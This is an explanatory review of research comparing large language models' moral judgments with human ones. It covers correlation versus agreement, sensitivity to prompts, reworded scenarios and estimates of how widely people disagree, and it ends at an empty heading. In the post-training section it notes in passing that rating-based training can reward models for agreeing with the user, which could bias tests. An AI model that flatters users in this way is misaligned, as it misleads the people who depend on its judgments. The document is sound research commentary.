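# How Closely Large Language Models' Moral Judgments Match Human Ones: Evidence, Measures of Agreement and Amplified Biases

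## What is compared when models and people judge the same cases

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. For several years, researchers have given LLMs the same moral cases that psychologists give to people and compared the answers. The work draws on moral psychology, computer science and philosophy. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that test LLMs' moral competence, with output doubling about every 14 months. In 52 of them, researchers scored the model against a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or experts' judgments.

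Some of the cases are minor everyday acts, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor can get in. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States rated this act on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and their average was −2.36. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the same instructions plus a few sample cases with ratings, and its average over ten runs was −3.47. Both averages rate the act as unethical, but the model's is harsher by 1.11 points.

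A yes-or-no question ("Was it wrong to close the door?") would hide the gap between a rater at −2 and a model at −3.5, since both would answer yes. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used a graded scale in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* because most people would call both lying and murder immoral, even though murder is far more severe. Written reasons can show differences that neither format captures. Two people could pick the same point on the scale, one because the neighbor was old and needed help, the other because shutting a door in anyone's face is rude.

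A moral scenario is any short description of an act or situation for people or models to judge. A moral dilemma is a scenario in which each option has a serious moral drawback. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a survey with both easy and hard cases, such as a driver who can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into them (easy) and a terminally ill mother in constant pain who asks her child to help her die (hard). Other studies ask which of two wrongs is worse or use real quarrels from an online forum. Some have the model label the moral content of a text, or ask how justifiable divorce or drinking is in a given country.

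Most studies use invented cases. Snoswell and colleagues counted artificial dilemmas in 37 of their 69 papers, staged everyday scenarios in 24 and real-world cases in only 14 (some papers used more than one kind). They rightly object that almost every test gives the model a case in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, so a good score on the elevator item doesn't show that a model would notice the closing door in an hour of security footage.

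### Human reference data

Researchers compare a model's answers with human answers, called the human reference data. A study can keep every individual answer, average the answers, or record only the majority verdict.

An average can hide disagreement between people. In the data of Schröder and colleagues, executing a squad of surrendering enemy troops got an average rating of −2.49, almost the same as the elevator door, in large part because people disagreed more about the execution. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 2.37 for the execution and 1.78 for the door. Because the scale stops at −4, a spread that wide means a fair number of people rated the killing near zero or above. GPT-4o-mini gave the execution −4 in all ten runs, so whether it failed to match people depends on which people it is compared with.

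A majority label doesn't show how divided people were. If 17 of 32 people find a behavior acceptable, the label is "acceptable", just as it would be if all 32 did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the share of "acceptable" verdicts from people with the share from models. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For the GPT models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average, and by about 34 points where people were most evenly divided. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

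Many papers call the majority label "ground truth". It is a record of what a particular group thought, and the group is seldom a cross-section of anybody: crowd workers on a platform, or Reddit users with time to comment. Snoswell and colleagues press a deeper objection, which a perfect sample would not cure. On most moral questions of any complexity, reasonable people disagree, and no neutral rule exists for turning their disagreement into a single answer. The totals may not even be coherent. Suppose three people rank three acts from worst to least bad:

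- lying, stealing, promise-breaking
- stealing, promise-breaking, lying
- promise-breaking, lying, stealing

Two of the three people think lying is worse than stealing, two think stealing is worse than promise-breaking, and two think promise-breaking is worse than lying. The majority's ranking is therefore circular, even though each person's ranking is consistent. A model that matched every majority label would reproduce the circular ranking. Snoswell and colleagues do accept that one answer is plainly right in some extreme cases, presumably including the case of the driver and the pedestrian.

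### Getting an answer out of a model

The researcher gives the model a prompt containing instructions, the scenario, a required form of answer and sometimes worked examples. Small changes to the prompt can change many of the model's verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to assign blame in dilemmas from a forum, giving the verdict first and the explanation after. Reversing that order, with nothing else changed, altered 22.8% of the verdicts.

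The model then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature, which the researcher sets. If a model has a 70% chance of answering "yes" and a 30% chance of answering "no" at T = 1, it answers "yes" about 89% of the time at T = 0.4, the setting that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. So the share of "yes" answers in a study depends partly on the temperature.

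Because of this randomness, researchers repeat the query. Over three runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1% of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's scenarios, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. However, ten runs of one model can't replace a sample of ten people. For the elevator door, the standard deviation across runs was 0.19, about a tenth of the spread across human raters. Dillion and colleagues conclude that an LLM can act as only a single participant.

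Repeating a question in one wording also doesn't show how the wording affects the answer. Scherrer and colleagues therefore put each scenario in six forms (three templates, each with the two actions in both orders), sampled several answers to each form, and used matching rules to assign every answer to an action. To estimate the probability that a model picks an action, they calculated the share of answers that picked it in each form and took the unweighted average of the six shares. They note that equal weighting is the analyst's choice and that other weights can lead to other conclusions.

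Averaging can also make a model's choices look more consistent than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, in 12 sets of choices per model, and checked whether the choices fit any consistent ranking. When all 12 sets were averaged, four of the five models showed a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as in an earlier study of people. For three of those four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 individual sets. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed or broke the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons.

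Wasson and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to the first token of its reply, not its written answers. This gives a precise number without repeated sampling. The method dates from models that could not reliably follow an instruction to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that their free text was often uninterpretable, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the available options. The method is riskier with chat models, because a reply may open with one option and then endorse another, or none. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities and text answers do not match in models trained to follow instructions. Wasson and colleagues themselves say that treating these probabilities as preferences is an assumption.

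Access to a model sometimes limits which measure researchers can use. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) scored models by the difference in log probability between sentences such as "drinking alcohol is always justifiable" and "never justifiable", averaged over five pairs of moral terms. OpenAI's chat interface did not provide these probabilities, so the study had GPT-4o give a numerical rating directly. A ranking of models in such a study therefore combines scores from two different methods.

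Models sometimes give no verdict. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave Llama 2 a series of choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Only 79.77% of the replies picked a case. The analysis dropped the rest as invalid, including statements that the model could not choose because both options involved deaths. Oh and Demberg call such a refusal a good response in principle, and many people would agree. Oh and Demberg also tried to block such answers with a prompt that forbade replies beginning with "I". When van Nuenen and Sachdeva submitted forum posts without instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%.

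The last choice is whether to ask what is right or what someone would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models with three questions about someone who witnesses a crime by a person they may know: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" When the culprit was a best friend burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered yes to "Is it right?", citing justice and safety, and no to "Do people?", citing loyalty. Across all the scenarios, every model's median rate of "yes" to "Is it right?" was above 90%. The rates for "Do people?" were far lower and varied much more with the closeness of the relationship, while those for "Do you?" stayed near those for "Is it right?" A study that compares people's own judgments of what is right with a model's predictions of what people do, or the reverse, may find a gap that comes only from asking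 different questions.

How similar two models seem can also depend on whether they are asked for advice or forced to choose a side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) forced six models to take sides on contested questions and, in separate conversations, had a simulated user ask for help with the same questions. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B looked almost identical as advisers, with no verdict in about 88% of replies. Under forced choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of those questions, and Sonnet on 4%.

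### Base models and post-training

A base model is an LLM trained only to predict text. Given the elevator scenario, it may continue with a rating, a second scenario or a piece of a short story, since all of these occur in its training data. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on people's ratings of its answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. So when a chat model's moral judgments resemble those of some group, the resemblance may come from the original text, the raters, or the developer's rules about what an assistant should say. Dillion and colleagues cite evidence that GPT models tended to overrepresent the views of liberal, richer and highly educated Americans, while some base models were closer to the views of moderate, lower-income, and Protestant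 or Catholic Americans. Training on ratings can also reward agreement with the user, which could bias any test whose prompt hints at a preferred answer.

### What the comparison is for

Dillion and colleagues asked whether a model could stand in for research participants. They compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. (Correlation, or Pearson's r, is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, whatever its slope and height.) To stand in for participants, a model has to reproduce people's answers as they are, including their spread and their mistakes. If people show omission bias, a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes are swapped, the model should show it too. It must also work on new scenarios, because researchers already have the results for old ones. Schröder and colleagues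 think this makes the model unnecessary, because each new use has to be checked against human answers, and a researcher who has collected those can use them instead. Dillion and colleagues were themselves cautious, calling their result one anecdote and suggesting that models are best used for trying out ideas and piloting questions, where an error does little harm.

Someone checking moral advice needs nearly the opposite, because a human bias is then a defect to avoid. Agreement with the majority is also weak evidence of quality because, as Russo and colleagues observe, people presumably depend on advice most in the gray areas where others disagree. Snoswell and colleagues propose reasonableness as the standard: verdicts within the range that reasonable people accept, adequate reasons, consistency across similar cases, and understandable mistakes. This standard seems right for advice, but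 it is much harder to score than a match with a label. Only 10 of the 69 papers they examined tried to judge whether verdicts were reasonable.

A third group of researchers uses the comparison to evaluate alignment, meaning whether a system's conduct fits human values, especially when it acts without supervision. They need to know how the model will behave in untested cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction by Haas and colleagues between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). A model could imitate moral reasoning without having any stable basis for its answers. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, in an account of a *Nature* paper that one of its researchers co-wrote with Google DeepMind and others, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that requires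 proof of competence first. Similar average ratings from models and people cannot prove competence. The test by Wasson and colleagues comes closer, because a model whose choices fit no ranking cannot be weighing one wrong against another in an orderly way. But they add that a model could pass the test by a process with no moral content.

Each result describes a particular model at a particular time, and most published tests used models that developers have since replaced. Of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, 57 appeared before 2025. Even recent papers can include older models, as *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, published in April 2026, does with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. In tests from November 2026, Wasson and colleagues and Pradhan and colleagues covered newer models such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but with step-by-step reasoning switched off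 or set to its minimum. People sometimes use these models with more reasoning.

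## Studies that compare average moral ratings

The correlation of 0.95 came from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Dillion and colleagues collected moral scenarios from five published papers, set 16 aside as worked examples and had the model rate the other 464 from −4 to +4. The acts included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. *how are those ai participants doing anyway*, an online review of research with simulated participants, reproduces the prompt, which consists of an instruction, four of the 16 examples picked at random, and the new scenario. The prompt therefore included some human ratings, which showed the model roughly how people use the scale.

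The team had expected a worse result. "At first I thought experiments would be off limits," Kurt Gray, a psychologist on the team, said in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). Older language models had reached a correlation of 0.79, and only on the cruder task of sorting acts into immoral or not. GPT-3.5 also beat Delphi, a model trained specifically on crowd workers' moral judgments. According to Schröder and colleagues, Delphi's developers reported that Delphi did better than GPT-4, presumably because they used a different test. Axios wrote that GPT-3.5's responses "correlated 95% with human ones", which is easy to misread as 95% of the answers matching.

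One of the five papers recorded its raters' age and gender, and the correlation was still above 0.93 within each age and gender group. These high correlations don't establish that the model captures differences between groups. If men and women, for example, give nearly the same average ratings, a model that closely matches one group will also match the other, even if it captures no difference between them.

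Leakage is a more serious worry. The scenarios came from published papers, so the model's training data might have included them along with their ratings. The team looked at how GPT-3.5 auto-completed text and concluded that the model had not simply memorized the scenarios. This kind of check detects word-for-word recall, but not what a model has learned from the many other texts in which people complain about acts such as stealing a parking space. That may not matter for predicting ratings of familiar acts, but it matters a great deal for unfamiliar ones.

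Dillion and colleagues also suggested why morality might be an easy subject for a language model. Moral judgments depend heavily on a few features of a scenario that the text usually states: whether someone acted on purpose, whether the act caused damage, and whether the victim was vulnerable. They expected less agreement between the model and people where intuitions compete, and found two examples in their data. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, a case that sets loyalty to the team against good sportsmanship, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 was harsher than people on killing enemies in war, which sets the harm against protecting one's comrades and country.

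Both misses could come from giving loyalty too little weight. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) supports this explanation. It tested later models on one of the same sources of scenarios, a set of 116 that Clifford and colleagues had given to a nationally representative sample of Americans. Most models gave care and fairness more weight relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity than people did. This makes it more likely that the miss on the coach scenario reflects a consistent tendency, though GPT-3.5's answers to two scenarios could not have established that alone.

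The paper's caveats are stronger than its reputation suggests. It calls the finding an anecdote and treats any model as a single participant. It also says that models tend to collapse many people's views into one typical opinion and capture averages better than variation. It predicts the best results for Western English speakers and no useful results for people such as the Hadza of Tanzania, whose culture the training data do not cover. It notes that even within the United States, most models fail to capture the views of people over 65 and the highly religious.

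### Could a model take the place of participants?

In a short reply published the same summer, *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) agree that the correlation is impressive but deny that it supports replacing human participants. They consider the three uses that Dillion and colleagues had proposed. They argue that generating hypotheses never involved participants, and that checking human data against a model's answers still requires someone to collect the human data. The third use, piloting questions, is meant to find out where people misread or struggle with an item, and they argue that a system built to process text well will not have trouble in the same places.

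Much of this agrees with what the 2023 paper claims. Dillion and colleagues say that models will probably never fully replace participants but may supplement them at certain stages. Harding and colleagues take the stronger thesis from the 2023 paper's title and a few suggestive sentences, and they fairly describe the paper's attitude to that thesis as "apparently optimistic, or at least open-minded". The two papers disagree on the narrower question of whether a model can ever stand in for people on something people have never been asked.

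Harding and colleagues make a good argument on that question. Suppose a researcher gives a model a new moral vignette and gets a surprising answer. Some population might judge the case that way, but the model might also have reacted to an irrelevant detail of the prompt, or the vignette might be too unlike anything in its training data. The researcher can't tell which from the answer alone and has to ask people. An unsurprising answer avoids this problem but teaches the researcher little.

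Dillion and colleagues had proposed, as a compromise, that researchers treat a model's answers as evidence that shifts their prior beliefs only slightly. Harding and colleagues accept this. If GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, they say, that gives a bit of reassurance that some people would too. To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that most people approve of such burns, and that the model is 1.5 times as likely to answer "good" if they do as if they don't. The odds of 70 to 30 become 105 to 30, and the probability rises to about 78%. Harding and colleagues object that many sources, such as a chat with a colleague, can shift a probability that much, and nobody would publish those as experimental data.

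One could object that scientists routinely trust instruments in new cases once the instruments have done well in old ones. Harding and colleagues consider a future model with such a good record that researchers remove people from the process. They reply that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model's training data come from a fixed past period. This means researchers would have to keep checking the model, but not necessarily in every study. The argument also has little force for questions on which opinion changes slowly, such as whether it is wrong to whip a pony. A better reason for caution is that a good record on old scenarios is reassuring only if new ones resemble them in whatever way the model's answers depend on.

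### Close in order, apart in value

Before asking about new scenarios, one can ask how good the record on old ones is. Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher who had co-written one of the five papers behind the 2023 scenarios, led a study in *Scientific Reports* that compared text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes the outcome. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, and yet in 52 of the 60 situations there were clear gaps between the two. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. (Correlation, which ignores a line's slope and height, does not register such gaps.)

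The seriousness of the "52 of 60" result depends on what counts as a gap. With a large sample, even tiny differences are statistically detectable. If 400 people rate a scenario and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.6, the standard error of their average is 1.6/√400, or 0.08, and a model only 0.16 points away would differ significantly at the usual 5% level. A count of detectable gaps can therefore be high even when the model's errors are too small to matter.

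*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by several members of the 2023 team and new co-authors, provides a more useful benchmark. The researchers repeatedly split their human raters into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings for each scenario. The typical difference was 0.23 points, and it was significantly greater than zero in all 1,000 splits. Since even two halves of the same human sample fail a strict test of agreement, a model that is off by a quarter of a point does about as well as can be expected.

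GPT-4o-mini's ratings in the item-by-item table of Schröder and colleagues are well outside that range. On their 30 scenarios in the original wording, the model's average rating differs from the human average by a mean of 0.89 points, nearly four times the yardstick. The model's average is also further from zero on every scenario except giving someone a coat in the cold. Grizzard's team found the same exaggeration in a different model with different raters. The difference is trivial for helping a colleague start a car and missing part of a concert (2.96 against 2.90 for humans), but large for lashing a pony that broke loose (−3.58 against −1.96).

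Grizzard's team also counted how many different scores each model used. Across the 60 situations, one model used nine and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of that gap arises because an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value, whereas one person choosing whole numbers from −4 to +4 has only nine options. The comparison is still fair if the model's score is meant to predict the human average, because identical scores for acts that people rate very differently are then errors, whatever caused them. A psychologist who relied on the model to pick two equally bad acts for an experiment could end up with two that people rate quite differently.

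### Rewording the scenarios

To test models on new scenarios, Schröder and colleagues took 30 scenarios from the 2023 set, put them all in the same format ("Person X ...") and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. In one case they changed a single letter, so that cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. If a model's ratings depend on the meaning, they should change when people's ratings do, whereas ratings that depend on the wording should stay roughly the same.

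The team collected ratings from 400 people in the United States and excluded those who failed an attention check, leaving 374. Each person rated either the original or the reworded items. Four models rated both: GPT-3.5-Turbo (a different version from the one in the 2023 study), GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. People and models got the same warning that some behaviors might seem bizarre but were not errors, and that they should rate them anyway.

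The 2023 result held up on the original items, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between each model's ratings and people's. On the reworded items, the correlations fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for CENTAUR and 0.64 for Llama. They fell because the models' ratings changed less than people's did when an item was reworded. The average human rating shifted by a mean of 2.20 points, compared with 1.25 for CENTAUR, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini.

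A few of the items, with average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini:

| Original act | People | Model | Reworded act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 | Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon | −2.51 | −3.80 | Running on the course to win a marathon | 1.22 | −3.90 |
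| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | 3.36 | 3.64 | Finding a briefcase and looking for its key | −0.47 | 3.74 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 | Paying debts before buying food for one's children | −0.32 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 | Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 | Closing the elevator on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
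| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | 3.05 | 3.78 | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 0.80 | 3.61 |

The marathon row is perhaps the most striking, because the model rated running on the course, as runners are supposed to, slightly worse than cheating. In the rats row, the model's rating did respond to the change, rising by more than two points, but it stayed negative when it should have been positive.

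Schröder and colleagues explain the pattern by how such models learn. Training rewards a model for continuing text in a way that resembles the training data, so one can expect it to do well on prompts worded like that data, but not necessarily on prompts that resemble it only in meaning. On this view, the 0.95 correlation reported in 2023 reflects scenarios phrased in familiar ways. The data fit this explanation, at least for the two GPT models. They would also fit a less damning one, in which the model treats "rightfully convicted" as a slip for the much more common "wrongfully convicted" and rates the sentence it thinks the writer intended. The model would still be failing to follow its instructions, which told it not to do this, but that might be easier to fix.

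The evidence that Llama and CENTAUR differ from people is less clear. Ratings of the original and reworded items correlated at 0.80 for Llama and 0.83 for CENTAUR, against 0.54 for people. With only 30 items, neither model's correlation differed significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests. The team therefore also used the Chow test, which checks whether one straight line can predict reworded ratings from original ones for people and a model together, or whether each needs its own line. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both models (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for CENTAUR). So the models' ratings did respond to the new meanings, but in a different way from people's. CENTAUR, which was built by training Llama on ten million human responses, did hardly better than Llama on this test.

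Some of the human ratings are odd too. People rated helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection as clearly ethical, with an average of 1.76. Perhaps some of them imagined a good reason for it, or misread "into" as "across". They also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.67. When raters are this divided, or this inattentive, it is hard to say what a model should have answered.

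### Better prompts and clearer scenarios

Dillion, Liu and colleagues focus on this weakness in their June 2026 reply. They asked people how confusing they found the scenarios. Schröder's reworded items averaged 2.70 for confusion, against 1.45 for the originals, and the reworded items also drew more varied moral ratings. Both confusion and variation were associated with larger errors by the models.

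They then tested how much of the models' poor performance this explained. In data pooled over four models, the error was 1.08 points larger on Schröder's reworded items than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63, and also adjusting for how much people's answers varied reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that unstable human answers probably explain a large part of the poor performance.

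"In large part" is about the strongest claim the numbers support. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so with 30 pairs of items the data are compatible both with no remaining gap and with the whole of the original one. Adjusting for human variation also requires care, because people's answers vary when a question is contested as well as when they are confused, and contested questions are the ones on which a researcher would most like a substitute to be accurate. Dillion, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this. Looking for a briefcase's key and feeding one's children are also not confusing scenarios. Most of the criticism would stand without the mosquito and kitten examples, which are easy to ridicule.

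The reply also reports a new experiment. The team wrote new versions of 72 scenarios from 2023, changing their meaning but keeping them coherent, then collected ratings from 727 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, rated all 144 old and new versions. Correlations with the human averages were 0.97 to 0.98 on the old versions and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average size of the errors was not significantly larger on the new versions.

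This is good evidence that the models can do more than reproduce ratings of published items. It only partly answers Schröder and colleagues, whose items reversed the meaning while keeping the wording nearly the same, which coherent rewrites need not do. The new versions also varied help, harm, the victim's vulnerability and the agent's intention, much the same features that the 2023 paper had described as easy for a language model to detect. A model could detect all of these and still miss the difference between "wrongfully" and "rightfully".

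The models' ratings also still differed in value from the human averages. The study reports mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's rating and the human average. Its square root gives a typical error in scale points, which is about 0.75 for Qwen, 1.0 for GPT-5, 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.4 for GPT-3.5. Qwen had the smallest error of the four but GPT-5 had the highest correlation, so which model ranks first depends on the measure. Even Qwen's error is well above the difference of 0.23 between two halves of the human sample, although the two measures are not quite the same, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

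Dillion, Liu and colleagues report that the three newer models showed no significant bias in one direction, and they suggest that newer models may have improved on those in Grizzard's study. Their test cannot support this suggestion because it averages signed errors (the model's rating minus the human one). Exaggeration raises these errors for good acts and lowers them for bad ones, so they can cancel out. In Schröder's table, GPT-4o-mini rates paying one's debts first 1.14 points too high and closing the elevator door 1.11 points too low, which averages out to almost zero. Its mean signed error over all 30 original items is only −0.15, even though it exaggerates on 29 of them. A better test would look at good and bad acts separately.

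#### Asking for the spread

The most practically useful part of the 2026 study concerns variation between people. Researchers have usually tried to estimate this variation by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and treating each answer as if it came from a different person, but the answers vary far too little. Dillion, Liu and colleagues repeated the question 500 times per scenario and compared this method with asking the model to describe how a group of people would respond. One prompt had the model imagine a sample of people rating the scenario and estimate the share who would choose each value from −4 to +4. Others asked for a standard deviation, which the team combined with an estimated average to build a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the ends of the scale.

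To score the results they used, among other measures, the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose value i and qᵢ is the share the model implies. The distance is the fraction of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If people split evenly between −2 and −3 and the model puts everyone at −3, the distance is 0.5.

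Repeated questioning gave an average distance of 0.61 across the four models. Building a distribution from an estimated average and standard deviation reduced this to 0.33. For GPT-5, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.27 when the model stated the shares directly. Weaker models performed poorly with that format, and Qwen gave usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

Part of the improvement might come from a change of question. For the moral scenarios, the repeated prompt asked the model how ethical the act was and did not mention any human sample, while the other prompts asked what people would say. But the team ran a second comparison on survey questions about family life from 32 countries, and there the repeated prompt did tell the model to answer as a randomly chosen participant. It was still the worst method by a wide margin: for GPT-4.1, on the pooled international answers, the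 distance was 0.52, against 0.13 for stated shares. So asking for the distribution does seem to help in its own right. (Correlations with average answers were much lower on these questions than on the scenarios, 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 at the level of single countries.)

A distance of 0.27 still means that more than a quarter of the answers are in the wrong place, and GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the real ones at only 0.53. More importantly, the method uses the model to predict what participants would say instead of using it as a participant. This seems the more sensible role, and the model's own answers do not have to match the ones it predicts. It does need a record of accurate predictions, and preferably some indication of when it is likely to be wrong.

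The models' stated confidence, which they rated from 1 to 7, was a poor guide to the size of their errors. Higher confidence went with slightly smaller errors for GPT-3.5 (r = −0.21), had no relation to errors for GPT-5 (−0.02), and went with larger errors for GPT-4o-mini (0.20). The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. The models were asked how confident they were in their own moral ratings, and a person can be quite sure that an act is wrong while knowing that most people would not mind it. On the family questions, the models had to predict the average human answer and rate their confidence in that prediction, which is the right question. For individual countries, Llama's confidence was slightly informative about its errors (−0.22) and GPT-4.1's was not (−0.04).

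The models were better at predicting where people would have difficulty. They reported lower confidence on scenarios that divided people, and GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with the actual confusion ratings, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 could apparently have identified several of Schröder and colleagues' items as confusing before anyone had rated them. This bears on Harding and colleagues' 2023 reply, which argued that language models could not take over the part of piloting that checks comprehension because they would not reproduce people's difficulties. A model can predict that a sentence will confuse people without being confused by it. If anything, though, the confidence scores strengthen Harding and colleagues' other argument, about surprising answers to new vignettes, because a researcher who gets a strange rating from GPT-5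 cannot tell from its reported confidence whether people would agree.

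## Why a high correlation can hide disagreement

On the original items of Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, even though the model exaggerated nearly all of them. The formula for Pearson's r explains how both can be true:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here hᵢ is the average human rating of act i, mᵢ is the model's rating of it, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all the acts. The formula uses only each rating's distance from its source's average, so adding 1 to every model rating leaves r unchanged. Multiplying every model rating by the same positive number also leaves r unchanged, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The value of r alone therefore doesn't show whether the model's ratings are harsher than people's overall, or more extreme.

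If five invented acts have average human ratings of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, and a model rates them −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the numerator of r is 30 and the denominator is √(22.5 × 40), also 30, so r is exactly 1. But the model's ratings differ from the human averages by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points, an average of 0.6, because it rates every act except the neutral one a third further from zero than people do. Grizzard's team found a less exact version of this pattern in the study that Ohio State University summarized.

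Medical researchers met the same problem decades earlier. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared a large and a small meter for peak flow, the speed at which a person can breathe out. They tested 17 colleagues and relatives, whose first readings on the large meter ranged from 178 to 656 liters per minute. The two meters correlated at 0.94, but by their estimate the small meter could read 80 liters per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which they considered unacceptable for treating patients. They also dismissed the correlation's p-value (below 0.001), because it would be surprising if two devices built to measure the same thing were unrelated. It would be just as surprising if a model's moral ratings were unrelated to people's when both consider murder worse than yelling at a server.

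### Mixing plainly good and plainly bad acts

The choice of acts also affects r. Suppose half the acts in a study are plainly good, with human averages centered on +3, and half are plainly bad, centered on −3, with a standard deviation of 0.7 within each half. The model's ratings have the same centers and spread, so they separate the good acts from the bad ones, but within each half they are unrelated to the human averages.

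In each source, the distance between the groups contributes 3², or 9, to the variance, and the spread within the groups contributes 0.7², or 0.49. The two sources share only the 9, so r = 9/9.49, or about 0.95. A cruder rule that gave +3 to every good act and −3 to every bad one would correlate even more highly, at 0.97.

The 0.95 happens to match GPT-3.5's correlation in the 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues. That correlation alone cannot rule out that GPT-3.5 merely sorted the scenarios into two groups, though nothing suggests that it did.

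Across the seven original acts in the table of reworded items above, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's at 0.99. Across the four good acts alone, the correlation is −0.57, because people rated finding the owner of a briefcase highest and the model rated it lowest. The model ranked the three bad acts in the same order as people did. Four acts are too few to support conclusions about the model in general, and its ratings of them differ by at most 0.22 points. But they show that the overall correlation can be 0.99 even when the model ranks the good acts differently from people.

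Bland and Altman found a milder form of this effect in their meters. The correlation was 0.88 for people with a peak flow under 500 liters per minute and 0.90 for people above that, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone. They wrote that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than overall. Researchers sometimes widen the range on purpose. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of chatbot behavior on 300 samples chosen to spread out the scores, and warns that this raises its agreement figures.

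When scores span a narrow range, by contrast, two sources can agree closely and still correlate weakly. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model and 16 human experts scored some qualities close to the maximum, which left little variation to correlate. For moral ratings, the simplest precaution is to compute r separately for good acts and bad acts, and to include enough acts in the middle of the scale.

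### Averages are easier to match than people

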